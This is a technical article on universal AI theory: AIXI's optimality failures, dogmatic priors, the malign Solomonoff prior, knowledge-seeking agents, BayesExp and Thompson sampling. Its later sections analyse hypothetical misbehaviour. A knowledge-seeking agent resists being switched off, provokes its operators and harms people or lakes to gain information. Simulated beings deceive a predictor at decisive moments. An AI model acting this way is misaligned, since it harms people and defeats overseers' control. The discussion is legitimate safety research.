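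Leike gives a short version of the proof, using an environment $\mu$ with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 every time. The exploratory action sends the agent through a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to where it started. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is just long enough that only a fraction $1/t$ of its discounted future lies beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor is 66 steps long if the agent enters at step 1,000 and 132 steps long if it enters at step 1,000,000.

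Suppose the agent kept entering the corridor forever. Each time, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero. By the convergence theorem for the agent's own policy, its estimate of that value would also approach zero. However, the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept the agent receives, so the agent's belief in $\mu$ never drops below the starting weight $w(\mu)$. The safe action is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so the agent always expects at least $w(\mu)/2$ from playing safe. Since it picks the policy with the highest expected value, its estimate for its own policy must also be at least $w(\mu)/2$. This contradicts the convergence to zero, so there must be some step $t_0$ after which the agent never enters the corridor again.

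A second environment is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, but after that the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience up to $t_0$ is the same in both environments, so it makes the same decision to stop. It then takes the safe action for the rest of time and sees what it expected. Its value stays at 1/2 when it could be 1, so it fails the weak definition as well as the strong one.

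Orseau called this the "good enough effect". In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, the agent stopped testing because of its particular prior and discount factor, and a more patient agent would have tested for longer. Patience doesn't help here, because the reward the agent expects to lose by testing grows with its horizon. A different universal prior doesn't help either. It changes $w(\mu)$, and therefore the step at which the agent stops testing, but $w(\mu)$ remains positive.

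The theorem is compatible with Bayes-optimality. The second environment has to specify the time $t_0$ and what happens then, and the agent gave it too little weight to justify another trip down the corridor. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much weight such environments deserve.

A Bayesian agent can do better in smaller classes of environments. Hutter proved that such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to every state. Exploring the whole environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, so the share of the horizon spent exploring shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The result fails if the horizon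 is bounded, and it doesn't apply to AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments with traps.

### What other agents can and cannot achieve

Lattimore and Hutter studied whether an agent that isn't Bayesian could meet the standard in every deterministic computable environment, where the history and the action determine the next percept. For deterministic policies, the answer depends on how the agent discounts the future.

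| Weight of step $k$ | Effective horizon | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma^k$ (geometric) | constant | impossible | possible, but only for an incomputable policy |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | proportional to the agent's age | impossible | impossible |

The argument against the strong version resembles Orseau's. In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. A deterministic agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal must reach some step $T$ after which it never presses down three times in a row, because each such run would cut its value from 0.5 to about 0.36. Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second environment that is the same except that, after step $T$, the third press of down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later press of down. Pressing down repeatedly would be worth $0.9^2 =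 0.81$, even with no reward for the first two presses, but the agent never makes three in a row and gets at most 0.5, so it is not strongly optimal in the second environment.

An agent that is only weakly asymptotically optimal can explore forever if it explores less and less often. This works only if each exploration is short compared with the agent's life so far. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, an environment can give its reward only after the agent presses down from step $t$ to step $2t$. Each time the agent finishes checking for such a reward, the check has taken up half its life so far, so its average reward never settles at the best level.

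No computable deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can run the program that computes the agent's next action and reward only the other action. Unlike Orseau's argument, this simpler one doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter describe a policy that does work. The agent searches a list of all deterministic computable environments for the first one that fits its history, and acts optimally for it. At each step $n$, it also starts a burst of $\log n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. That makes about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions in the first million steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the agent will at some point try, by chance, whatever sequence of actions would show that its current model is wrong. The bursts are also rare enough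 that their effect on the agent's average performance shrinks to zero.

Leike stresses that the impossibility results hold only for deterministic policies. The proof builds its second environment around a known step $T$, but an agent that explores at random has no such step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent that explores with a varying probability can satisfy even the strong definition if its horizon is bounded. AIXI can regain this kind of guarantee if its designer adds exploration that it would not choose by maximizing expected reward.

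### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. With a bad enough prior, AIXI may never explore. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how to construct a prior that can make AIXI follow any given computable policy, even a bad one.

Take the two-button example, and let the chosen policy be "always press left". The construction starts from an ordinary mixture $\xi$ and adds a punishing world $\nu$. As long as the agent presses left, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. The first time the agent presses anything else, $\nu$ switches to a reward of 0 and stays there forever. The new mixture gives most of its weight to the punishing world:

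$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, say 0.01. The weights add up to less than one, which the formalism allows. After normalising, the agent assigns probability 100/101 to the punishing world and 1/101 to the ordinary mixture.

If the agent departs from the policy, it gets nothing with probability 100/101, and at most a reward of 1 per step otherwise. Departing is therefore worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Pressing left is worth 1/2 once the agent has seen it give 1/2, so the agent presses left. $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to the percept that follows, so the agent's belief in the punishing world stays at 100/101, and it faces the same comparison at the next step.

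After a single press of left, an agent with the ordinary prior and a discount factor of 0.9 would try right, since a 1/3 chance of success is well above the 1/11 it needs. The dogmatic agent never tries right, even if doing so would double its reward for the rest of its life.

The agent will abandon the policy only if it comes to expect $\varepsilon$ or less from following it. A comment in the online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an AIXI whose prior makes it repeatedly output "I am stupid". Its operator could try to stop this by withholding all reward. But if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the operator might not be able to withhold it consistently enough, because occasional accidental rewards, perhaps from a hardware fault, would keep the agent's expectations above $\varepsilon$.

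Leike notes that AIXI can therefore get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward in a bandit problem. In a task where it earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can get stuck on a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime and uses a universal computer that takes random bits from the start of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same expected reward over the agent's whole life, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one action over another.

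### Why the dogmatic prior counts as universal

The dogmatic prior includes all of $\xi$, multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$, so it still gives every computable environment a positive weight and is therefore universal. The punishing world is a legitimate hypothesis because a program that can run $\xi$ and the chosen policy can also check whether the agent has departed from that policy.

The same prior also results from choosing a particular universal computer. On this dogmatic computer, the punishing world has a very short program, and each ordinary program needs a prefix of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The prefix is about 7 bits for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and about 20 bits for $\varepsilon$ = 0.000001.

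Such a prefix hardly matters for pure prediction, because by Solomonoff's bound 7 extra bits add at most about 2.4 to the total expected squared error. For an agent, the same 7 bits can be enough to rule out every action that would correct the error they introduce. This is why AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that makes the choice of computer harmless for prediction.

### The dispute over whether AIXI is objectively best

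Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Dogmatic priors, introduced in a paper Hutter co-wrote, make that expectation hard to defend.

The Legg–Hutter intelligence score can't settle the matter, because it also depends on a choice of prior. AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value if it is given the dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores that low. The agent will follow this policy until discounting makes later rewards negligible, so it will get nearly the same score. It is still an AIXI, with a universal prior and a Bayes-optimal policy.

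We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose the measure gives 99% of its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a measure that gives it a score very close to the maximum.

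Pareto optimality fails as a criterion for the opposite reason, since every policy satisfies it. Leike's proof needs only environments with finitely many states, so considering only fairly simple environments would not make the criterion any stricter.

Leike concludes that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both objective and nontrivial. Of the criteria Leike examines, only asymptotic optimality is both, and AIXI fails it. But asymptotic optimality depends only on behavior in the limit, so an agent can waste its first billion steps and still qualify. We therefore learn less about AIXI's competence over a realistic lifetime from Orseau's theorem than from the dogmatic prior, which makes the agent go wrong from its first action. Even so, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* allows that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI.

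### Choosing a natural programming language

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic computer. In the *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* discussion, one suggestion is to base the prior on an ordinary language such as C++, without adding any peculiar features. Several participants felt instinctively that this would avoid the problem, but agreed that their instinct didn't prove it.

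In an ordinary programming language, a world that punishes departures from a particular policy takes a longer program than the same world without the punishment, because the extra code must describe both the policy and the punishment. A world that rewards departures forever would need about the same amount of extra code, so the two might roughly cancel out in the agent's plans. The dogmatic prior keeps the agent on the policy only because its designer gave the punishing world far more weight.

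Turning this into a definition of a natural computer has proved difficult. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, hoping that the ranking would settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept a computer only if short programs can translate between it and some reference computer in both directions. Leike notes that this moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer. The filter is also weak, because both translations can be short. One takes 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and the length of the other depends mainly on how complicated the chosen policy is, so a simple policy such as "always press left" keeps it short.

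Orseau's theorem covers every universal prior, so it would still apply to one based on a perfectly natural language. At most, choosing such a language would give us an agent that stops testing for reasons we would find sensible.

### Giving the agent data before it acts

Another reply is to accept an imperfect prior and try to correct it with experience. A participant in the same discussion proposes a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions.

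This works well against the simplest dogmatic prior. If the operator forces the agent to press right once and the agent receives a reward of 1, that reward refutes the punishing world and leaves the agent with the ordinary mixture $\xi$. On Leike's reading, a theorem of Hutter's supports the general idea that a Bayesian agent, which may not explore enough on its own, can learn to act optimally if some other policy explores enough for it. More data from pressing left alone would not have the same effect, because the punishing world predicts those data as well as any other hypothesis does.

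It is unclear how the operator would know when the agent has learned enough. One objection in the discussion uses the example of a hypothesis that matches our universe, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No sane training phase would include that test, so the agent's belief in the hypothesis depends entirely on its prior. A prior can also favour a world that starts to punish departures one step after training ends. When forced exploration ends, the agent is therefore in the situation Orseau's theorem covers, where the world may change after testing stops.

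The objector goes further, arguing that an agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, and that a limited training phase may not repair a bad one. Forced exploration might still fix some priors in between, but the objector knew of no proposal for such a prior. A minimum rate of exploration that ignores the prior would also be unacceptable. If two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the experiment that would decide between them destroys the universe under one of them, then the decision to run it has to depend on how plausible that theory is.

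### Hypotheses that predict correctly until it matters

Dogmatic priors arise only from an unusual choice of universal Turing machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior contains misleading hypotheses even when the machine is an ordinary one. Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Some short programs simulate whole universes, because the rules of a universe can be very simple. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. To make predictions, such a program must also produce output, for example by reading one particular cell at regular intervals. If the simulation runs for long enough, intelligent beings with goals may arise in it. Over time, they could gain control of more and more of their universe, including the places from which a simple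 program would read its output.

The beings might work out that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could control the output channel so that their program's predictions match the data those people see until a decision the beings want to influence. The beings would then switch to whatever prediction serves their goals.

This matters only if the beings' program has substantial weight compared with the intended hypothesis, which describes our physics and then picks out the right sensor. Picking out one camera among everything in the universe takes a lot of bits. The beings could use fewer bits by imitating only data streams that are likely to matter. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they might choose. They would sample civilisations, see which inputs those civilisations feed to Solomonoff induction, and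 favour the inputs that are most probable under the prior and most valuable to corrupt. The intended hypothesis has no built-in preference for important sensors. If that difference made the beings' program 10 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, it would have about 1,000 times as much weight.

The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the critical moment, so no test before then changes their relative weights. A passive predictor would discover the deception when the next bit arrived, but AIXI might not. If the misleading hypothesis predicted disaster after some untried action, AIXI could avoid the action and never see the prediction fail, just as AIXI with the dogmatic prior never sees the predicted punishment fail to occur.

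Solomonoff's error bound limits the inductor's total error but not when the errors occur, so it doesn't rule out a serious failure caused by the beings' program. One objection is that the program loses weight to the true hypothesis if it predicts wrongly, and so can do only limited damage in the long run. But the bound allows a total error of about 35 for a 100-bit source, and one confident wrong prediction adds only about 1. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example where a single failure could be serious. People ask the inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, and act on the prediction before the year is over.

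Another objection is that the beings may not be able to understand the universal prior well enough to manipulate it, because it includes programs far more demanding than their own universe could run. In the discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic points out that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. The reply is that such gaps are common, because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency. That makes a gap plausible, but it doesn't establish that one exists for this problem.

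The comparison of program lengths is also open to dispute. If a preference for important sensors saves so many bits, a program could include that preference directly, without simulating anyone. The beings would dominate only if simulating a universe that happens to produce them takes fewer bits than writing the preference down. Both lengths are very hard to estimate.

Cole Wyeth objected to Christiano's malign prior argument on the grounds that the universal prior leads to correct reasoning. If it gives significant weight to the possibility that someone is simulating its data and will interfere, perhaps we should too, in which case there is no attack to worry about. Wyeth partly withdraws this objection in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), because Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which an agent or predictor is computing its predictions.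 A reasoner inside the world therefore need not share the probabilities it assigns to being simulated.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction, and that a more general argument leads to the same worry. If so, replacing the universal prior with another one might not remove the worry. A commenter on Wyeth's post was unconvinced by any version of the argument and expected it to fail once someone tried to formalise it. The commenter also noted that any robot we could build would have to approximate Solomonoff induction, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

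## Agents that seek information instead of reward

AIXI stops testing once it expects further tests to lower its total reward. An agent that doesn't seek reward has no such reason to stop. In 2011 Laurent Orseau described the first universal knowledge-seeking agent, which uses the same kind of hypotheses as AIXI and plans ahead in the same way, but maximises expected information. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, in implementation, such agents differ from a Bayes-optimal reward seeker only in their utility function, the rule that scores each step.

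### Measuring what an experiment teaches

The idea comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, with no decision waiting on the result. The measure Lindley proposed builds on Claude Shannon's entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \log_2 w(\nu)$$

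Belief split evenly between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, belief split evenly among eight has 3 bits, and certainty has 0. The information an experiment is expected to provide is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs before it minus their expected entropy afterwards.

Bayesian experimental design uses measures of this kind to choose between experiments, such as different placements of a set of sensors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Learning from Experiments* defines the expected information gain as the average KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the data. This average always equals Lindley's, although the two measures can disagree about a single result. Suppose a scientist gives one theory a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.1, and then gets a result nine times as likely under the rival. Both theories now have a probability of 1/2, and the scientist's entropy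 has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain by Lindley's measure is −0.53 bits. The KL divergence is positive, at 0.74 bits, because it measures how far the beliefs moved.

In reinforcement learning, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a curious agent should earn reward for progress in compressing its data. Such an agent should lose interest in random data, which can't be compressed. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces knowledge-seeking agents back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. Orseau applied the goal of seeking knowledge to AIXI's setting, where the agent considers every computable environment and plans a series of tests, each of which can depend on earlier results.

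### Two ways to score information

The agent that Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced is an entropy-seeking agent. It looks for percepts that its mixture considers unlikely. The value of a policy $\pi$ up to step $m$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{Ent}}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\!\left[ -\log_2 \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m}) \right]$$

A series of percepts scores 3 bits if the mixture gives it a probability of 1/8, and zero if the mixture predicts it with certainty. The value is the agent's expected score. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, also lists a variant that scores each percept by minus its probability. This score can't go above zero, whereas the logarithmic score grows without limit as percepts become rarer.

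Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced this with an information-seeking agent. It scores percepts by how much they change its beliefs about which environment it is in:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h_{<t})$$

This is the expected information gain used earlier to define a test. It equals the expected drop in the posterior's entropy between step $t$ and step $m$, so the agent does what Lindley's experimenter would do, but over many steps. Both formulas stop at a finite step $m$ because the totals might otherwise be infinite. Leike notes that discounting would also prevent this, and that a prior with finite entropy would be enough for the information seeker.

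A short calculation shows how the two values are related:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{Ent}} = V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}} + \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu^{\pi} \mid h_{<t})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the percepts within each environment. It measures noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. Unlike the information seeker, the entropy seeker counts this noise as if it were information.

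### The two levers

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two levers. Lever A shows heads under the first hypothesis and tails under the second. Lever B rolls a fair eight-sided die under both.

For lever A, the mixture assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so the result has 1 bit of entropy. Whichever hypothesis is true, it assigns the actual result a probability of 1, twice as much as the mixture does. The KL divergence is therefore $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit under both hypotheses, and so is the average. For lever B, the mixture and both hypotheses assign each face a probability of 1/8, so the KL divergence is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits under both hypotheses.

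| | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the result | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Noise | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Information about the hypotheses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Preferred by | information seeker | entropy seeker |

A longer horizon doesn't help the entropy seeker. When it plans ten steps ahead, it expects 30 bits from rolling the die every time and 28 bits from pulling lever A once and rolling the die nine times. It never pulls lever A, so it never finds out which hypothesis is true. The variant that scores minus the probability makes the same mistake, because it scores lever A at −1/2 and lever B at −1/8.

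The information seeker pulls lever A and learns the answer. After that, both levers are worth zero to it, so it has no preference between them.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau expected the newer agent to do better, even without noise, by moving between sources of information instead of staying too long with one, but described this as an impression, not a theorem.

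### What the agents provably learn

If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise term is zero and the two agents have the same values. An agent that also considers noisy hypotheses may still seek the noise they predict, even if the true environment is deterministic.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, where optimality is measured by information instead of reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) describes the ideal agent that the learning agent should approach. The ideal agent chooses its actions with full knowledge of the true environment, but scores the results by the beliefs of an agent without that knowledge. Orseau's original proof for the entropy seeker holds for a certain class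 of horizon functions.

The example of the two levers shows that the entropy seeker can fail in stochastic environments. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the information seeker learns in a stronger sense than AIXI does. It eventually predicts the consequences of actions it does not take, while the convergence theorem for AIXI covers only the actions AIXI takes.

The value formula helps to explain this result. It is a sum of terms that are never negative, so the term for the true environment $\mu$ can't exceed the whole sum, and the whole sum can't exceed the value of the best policy:

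$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\mu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t})$$

Suppose the most informative policy would bring the agent only a millionth of a bit of information, and the agent's belief in the true environment is 1/1,000. Then the mixture's predictions differ from the truth by at most a thousandth of a bit under every policy, including those the agent will never follow. With probability 1, the belief in the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so this bound approaches zero as the remaining information runs out. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can't expect to collect more information in total than that entropy.

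AIXI can keep choosing a safe action forever, because the action can still yield reward after its results become predictable. An information-seeking agent would learn nothing more from repeating the action at that point, so it has no reason to do so.

The dogmatic prior from the two-button example keeps AIXI pressing left for the rest of its life, but it does not keep an information seeker doing so. After one press of left, the information seeker expects 0 bits from pressing left again and 0.032 bits from pressing right, so it presses right. If right gives nothing, it can then press left to find out whether it is in the punishing world. It expects 0.089 bits from the two presses together, which is all the uncertainty it had before them.

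The agent can predict accurately without identifying the true environment. For example, emeralds might always be green, or they might turn blue on a date far beyond the agent's horizon. No test available now can distinguish these hypotheses, but they lead to the same predictions within the horizon. The theorem also concerns the long run, so we can't use it to work out how soon the predictions become good.

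### Traps delay a test but may not prevent it

Orseau and colleagues also show that the information seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explained in the interview that the agent gives no value to entering a room where nothing ever changes, even though it could predict everything there. The agent values changes in its beliefs, and a room it can already predict would not change them.

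By contrast, the agent can learn something by opening an unmarked door. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the door leads to a trap where the agent will learn nothing more. Opening it to find out gives the agent an expected 0.08 bits of information. If the agent also has 100 bits to learn elsewhere, opening the door first would create a 1% chance of losing them all, an expected loss of 1 bit. The best plan is to learn everything else before opening the door. If its horizon is long enough, the agent does open the door, because it would otherwise miss the expected 0.08 bits.

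AIXI may never open such a door. The information seeker has less to lose as it learns more, so the danger only makes it wait longer before opening the door. The theorem about untried actions also suggests that it will eventually open the door, because otherwise it could not learn to predict what happens when it does.

### When probabilities don't add up to one

Leike and Hutter found that the entropy seeker can go wrong even when the percepts contain no random noise, because some programs in the universal mixture may stop producing percepts.

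The example has two equally likely environments and two actions, α and β, and the agent cares only about the next percept. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. This percept is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so it reveals which environment is the true one. Action β produces a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is 0 in both environments and doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

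The mixture gives each of the two percepts after α a probability of 0.05, and the percept after β a probability of 0.5. The entropy-seeking values are

$$\alpha: \; -2 \cdot 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.432 \qquad\qquad \beta: \; -0.5 \log_2 0.5 = 0.5$$

The agent therefore picks β and learns nothing. It treats the chance that the environment ends as uncertainty about the percept.

Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by normalising, which means dividing the probabilities at each step by their sum. The two percepts after α then have probability 1/2 each, so α has a value of 1 bit. The percept after β has probability 1, so β has a value of zero, and the agent picks α. Normalising does not make the mixture a worse predictor, because it never lowers the probability of any percept.

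Counting the end of the environment as a third possible result would not have the same effect. Action α would then have 0.57 bits of entropy and β would have 1 bit, so the entropy seeker would still choose β. The information seeker would choose α, because the environment is equally likely to end under both hypotheses.

The normalised agents are still incomputable, but Leike and Hutter prove that policies within any fixed distance of the best are limit computable. This means a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although no one can tell when it has. They prove only a weaker bound for exactly optimal policies.

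### Does the agent need a teacher?

Orseau presented the 2011 agent as "completely autonomous". AIXI depends on rewards that a teacher has to define, whereas a knowledge seeker gets its goal from its own beliefs. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), criticizes AIXI more cautiously, saying one can argue that an agent dependent on a teacher is an incomplete definition of general intelligence.

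Nobody has to supply rewards while the agent runs. Orseau also argued in the interview that this ends the conflict between exploration and exploitation, because the agent is only meant to explore. But its designer still has to choose the hypotheses, their starting weights and the horizon, and these choices determine what counts as information. For example, lever A is worth 1 bit to an agent that is evenly divided between the two hypotheses, but only 0.08 bits to one that is already 99% sure of the first.

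The way the designer divides up the hypotheses can also affect which experiment the agent chooses, even if it has no effect on any prediction. Suppose lever B works only once. One designer writes a single hypothesis in which the lever gives a random face. Another writes eight equally likely hypotheses, each naming the face that will come up. Both agents predict each face with probability 1/8, but the first expects to learn nothing from lever B, while the second expects to learn 3 bits from it and prefers it to lever A. AIXI would act the same under either description, because its action rule uses only the mixture. A universal prior contains both kinds of hypothesis and weights them by program length, so the choice of universal computer affects how curious the agent is about a particular lever.

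In Bayesian experimental design, a person chooses which unknown quantity is worth learning about before anyone calculates the information gain. The universal information seeker isn't restricted to a chosen quantity, so it values a bit of information about the cause of a disease as much as one about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach, unless one of them would help it learn more later. Its designer doesn't have to specify a task, but gives up control over what the agent studies.

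### Effects on things people value

Neither value function subtracts anything for the damage a test does. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a certain fish lives in a lake and considers both answers equally likely. A water sample gives the right answer 90% of the time, which is worth 0.53 bits. Draining the lake settles the question, which is worth 1 bit. If the agent can carry out only one test and has nothing else to learn there, it will drain the lake.

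The agent does have some reason to preserve things. It may be able to learn much more from a living lake than from an empty one, and destroying the lake early would lose that information. But the agent has this reason only as long as it expects to learn more from the lake intact than from destroying it. After it has studied the lake thoroughly, draining it may be the most informative action left. If it would learn nothing from draining the lake either, it is indifferent between draining it and leaving it alone, as it is between the two levers once it knows the answer.

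Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge seeker is interested in every part of its environment, especially the more complex parts. People are complex, so such an agent might study them for a long time. However, it could study how people respond to illness or fear without caring about their welfare, and some of the most informative experiments on people would be very harmful. We can only conjecture how a universal information seeker would treat a world like ours. The theorems describe what it learns but place no limit on the harm it does while learning.

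Giving an information-seeking agent low rewards after it causes damage does not deter it, because it treats a reward as just another percept. A punishment it can predict has no effect on its plans. If it can't predict how the operators would punish it, it may even provoke them, provided it expects to learn something about them by doing so.

The agent could also be difficult to switch off. Ring and Orseau argue informally that a knowledge seeker must prevent its environment from modifying its code to keep choosing actions intelligently. That environment includes any operator with access to the off switch. They also argue that the agent would not care about survival for its own sake, because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

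Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, mainly because it has less to gain than other agents from faking its own inputs. This gives the agent more reason to pursue its goal in the real world, but it can still do damage in the process, such as by draining lakes.

A designer could limit the problem by using information seeking only in bursts, inside an agent that otherwise pursues reward. The designer could also score the agent by its information gain minus a penalty for damage. Someone would then have to decide what counts as damage and how many bits to subtract for each kind, so the agent would again depend on a person to define its goal.

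## Reward-seeking agents with added exploration

BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in his 2013 doctoral thesis, seeks information in bursts and reward the rest of the time. It can run tests that AIXI would skip and still use what it learns to earn reward. Other agents add exploration in different ways, such as acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis or on the most optimistic one. Each of these agents has some form of the asymptotic optimality that AIXI lacks, though the conditions differ.

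### BayesExp

BayesExp has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero over time. In the version that Leike presents, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within one effective horizon.
2. If this is above $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the policy with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would.

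With the dogmatic prior in the two-button example, the agent expects to gain 0.089 bits of information by pressing right and then checking for punishment, no matter how often it has pressed left. AIXI always presses left, but BayesExp presses right as soon as its threshold falls below 0.089 bits.

A burst of exploration has to last a full horizon because a reward may come only after a long series of unrewarded actions. Leike shows that an agent that explores for a full horizon only finitely often can repeatedly fall short of the best value by a fixed amount.

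Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including those that involve chance. The proof requires that the horizon not shrink over time and that the ratio $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grow more slowly than $t$, where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the length of a burst. With geometric discounting, a threshold of $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ meets the ratio condition, but $1/t$ falls too fast.

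When BayesExp is not exploring, it could learn at most $\varepsilon_t$ bits within its horizon, whichever policy it followed. Its predictions are then nearly right for every policy, including those it doesn't follow, so the policy that looks best is close to optimal. Its overall performance also depends on how much time it spends exploring.

### The finite-information argument

BayesExp spends a shrinking share of its time exploring because its expected lifetime information gain, like a knowledge seeker's, can't exceed the entropy of its prior.

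For example, an agent with a prior entropy of 10 bits will make, on average, at most 1,000 bursts with an expected information gain above 0.01 bits each. At a discount factor of 0.9, a burst with a tolerance of 0.01 lasts 44 steps. If the threshold is still at least 0.01 after a million steps, the bursts will have taken at most 44,000 of those steps on average, or 4.4%. More generally, the expected exploration time up to step $t$ is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w) \cdot H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$, and this bound shrinks as a fraction of $t$ under Lattimore's condition.

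These averages are taken over the agent's own mixture. In the true environment $\mu$, the expected number of bursts may be up to $1/w(\mu)$ times as large. That multiple can be huge, but it is fixed, so the share of time spent exploring still shrinks to zero.

If the prior's entropy is infinite, the bound is infinite too and the argument fails. The usual universal prior, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, does have infinite entropy. To see why, take a list of environments in which a button starts to pay at step $n$, one for each $n$. A program can specify $n$ in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant, so environment $n$ has a weight of at least

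$$\frac{c}{n (\log_2 n)^2}$$

for some constant $c$. A hypothesis with weight $w$ adds $w \log_2(1/w)$ to the entropy, which here is at least about $c/(n \log_2 n)$. The weights have a finite sum, but these contributions do not. Their total grows without limit, although extremely slowly.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* avoids the problem by using weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, which have finite entropy and are still positive for every computable environment. The change can be small. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an environment with a 100-bit description has half its usual weight before normalising. An agent with the standard prior might also explore for a shrinking share of its time, but proving this would take a different argument.

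### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. It doesn't calculate information gain, and it draws an environment with a posterior probability of 10% about a tenth of the time. William Thompson proposed the method for bandit problems in 1933.

With the dogmatic prior, the world in which the right button gives a reward of 1 has a probability of 1/303 after the agent first presses the left button. Pressing left again doesn't change this probability, so the agent needs 303 draws on average before it tries the right button. If each draw lasts 44 steps, that takes about 13,000 steps.

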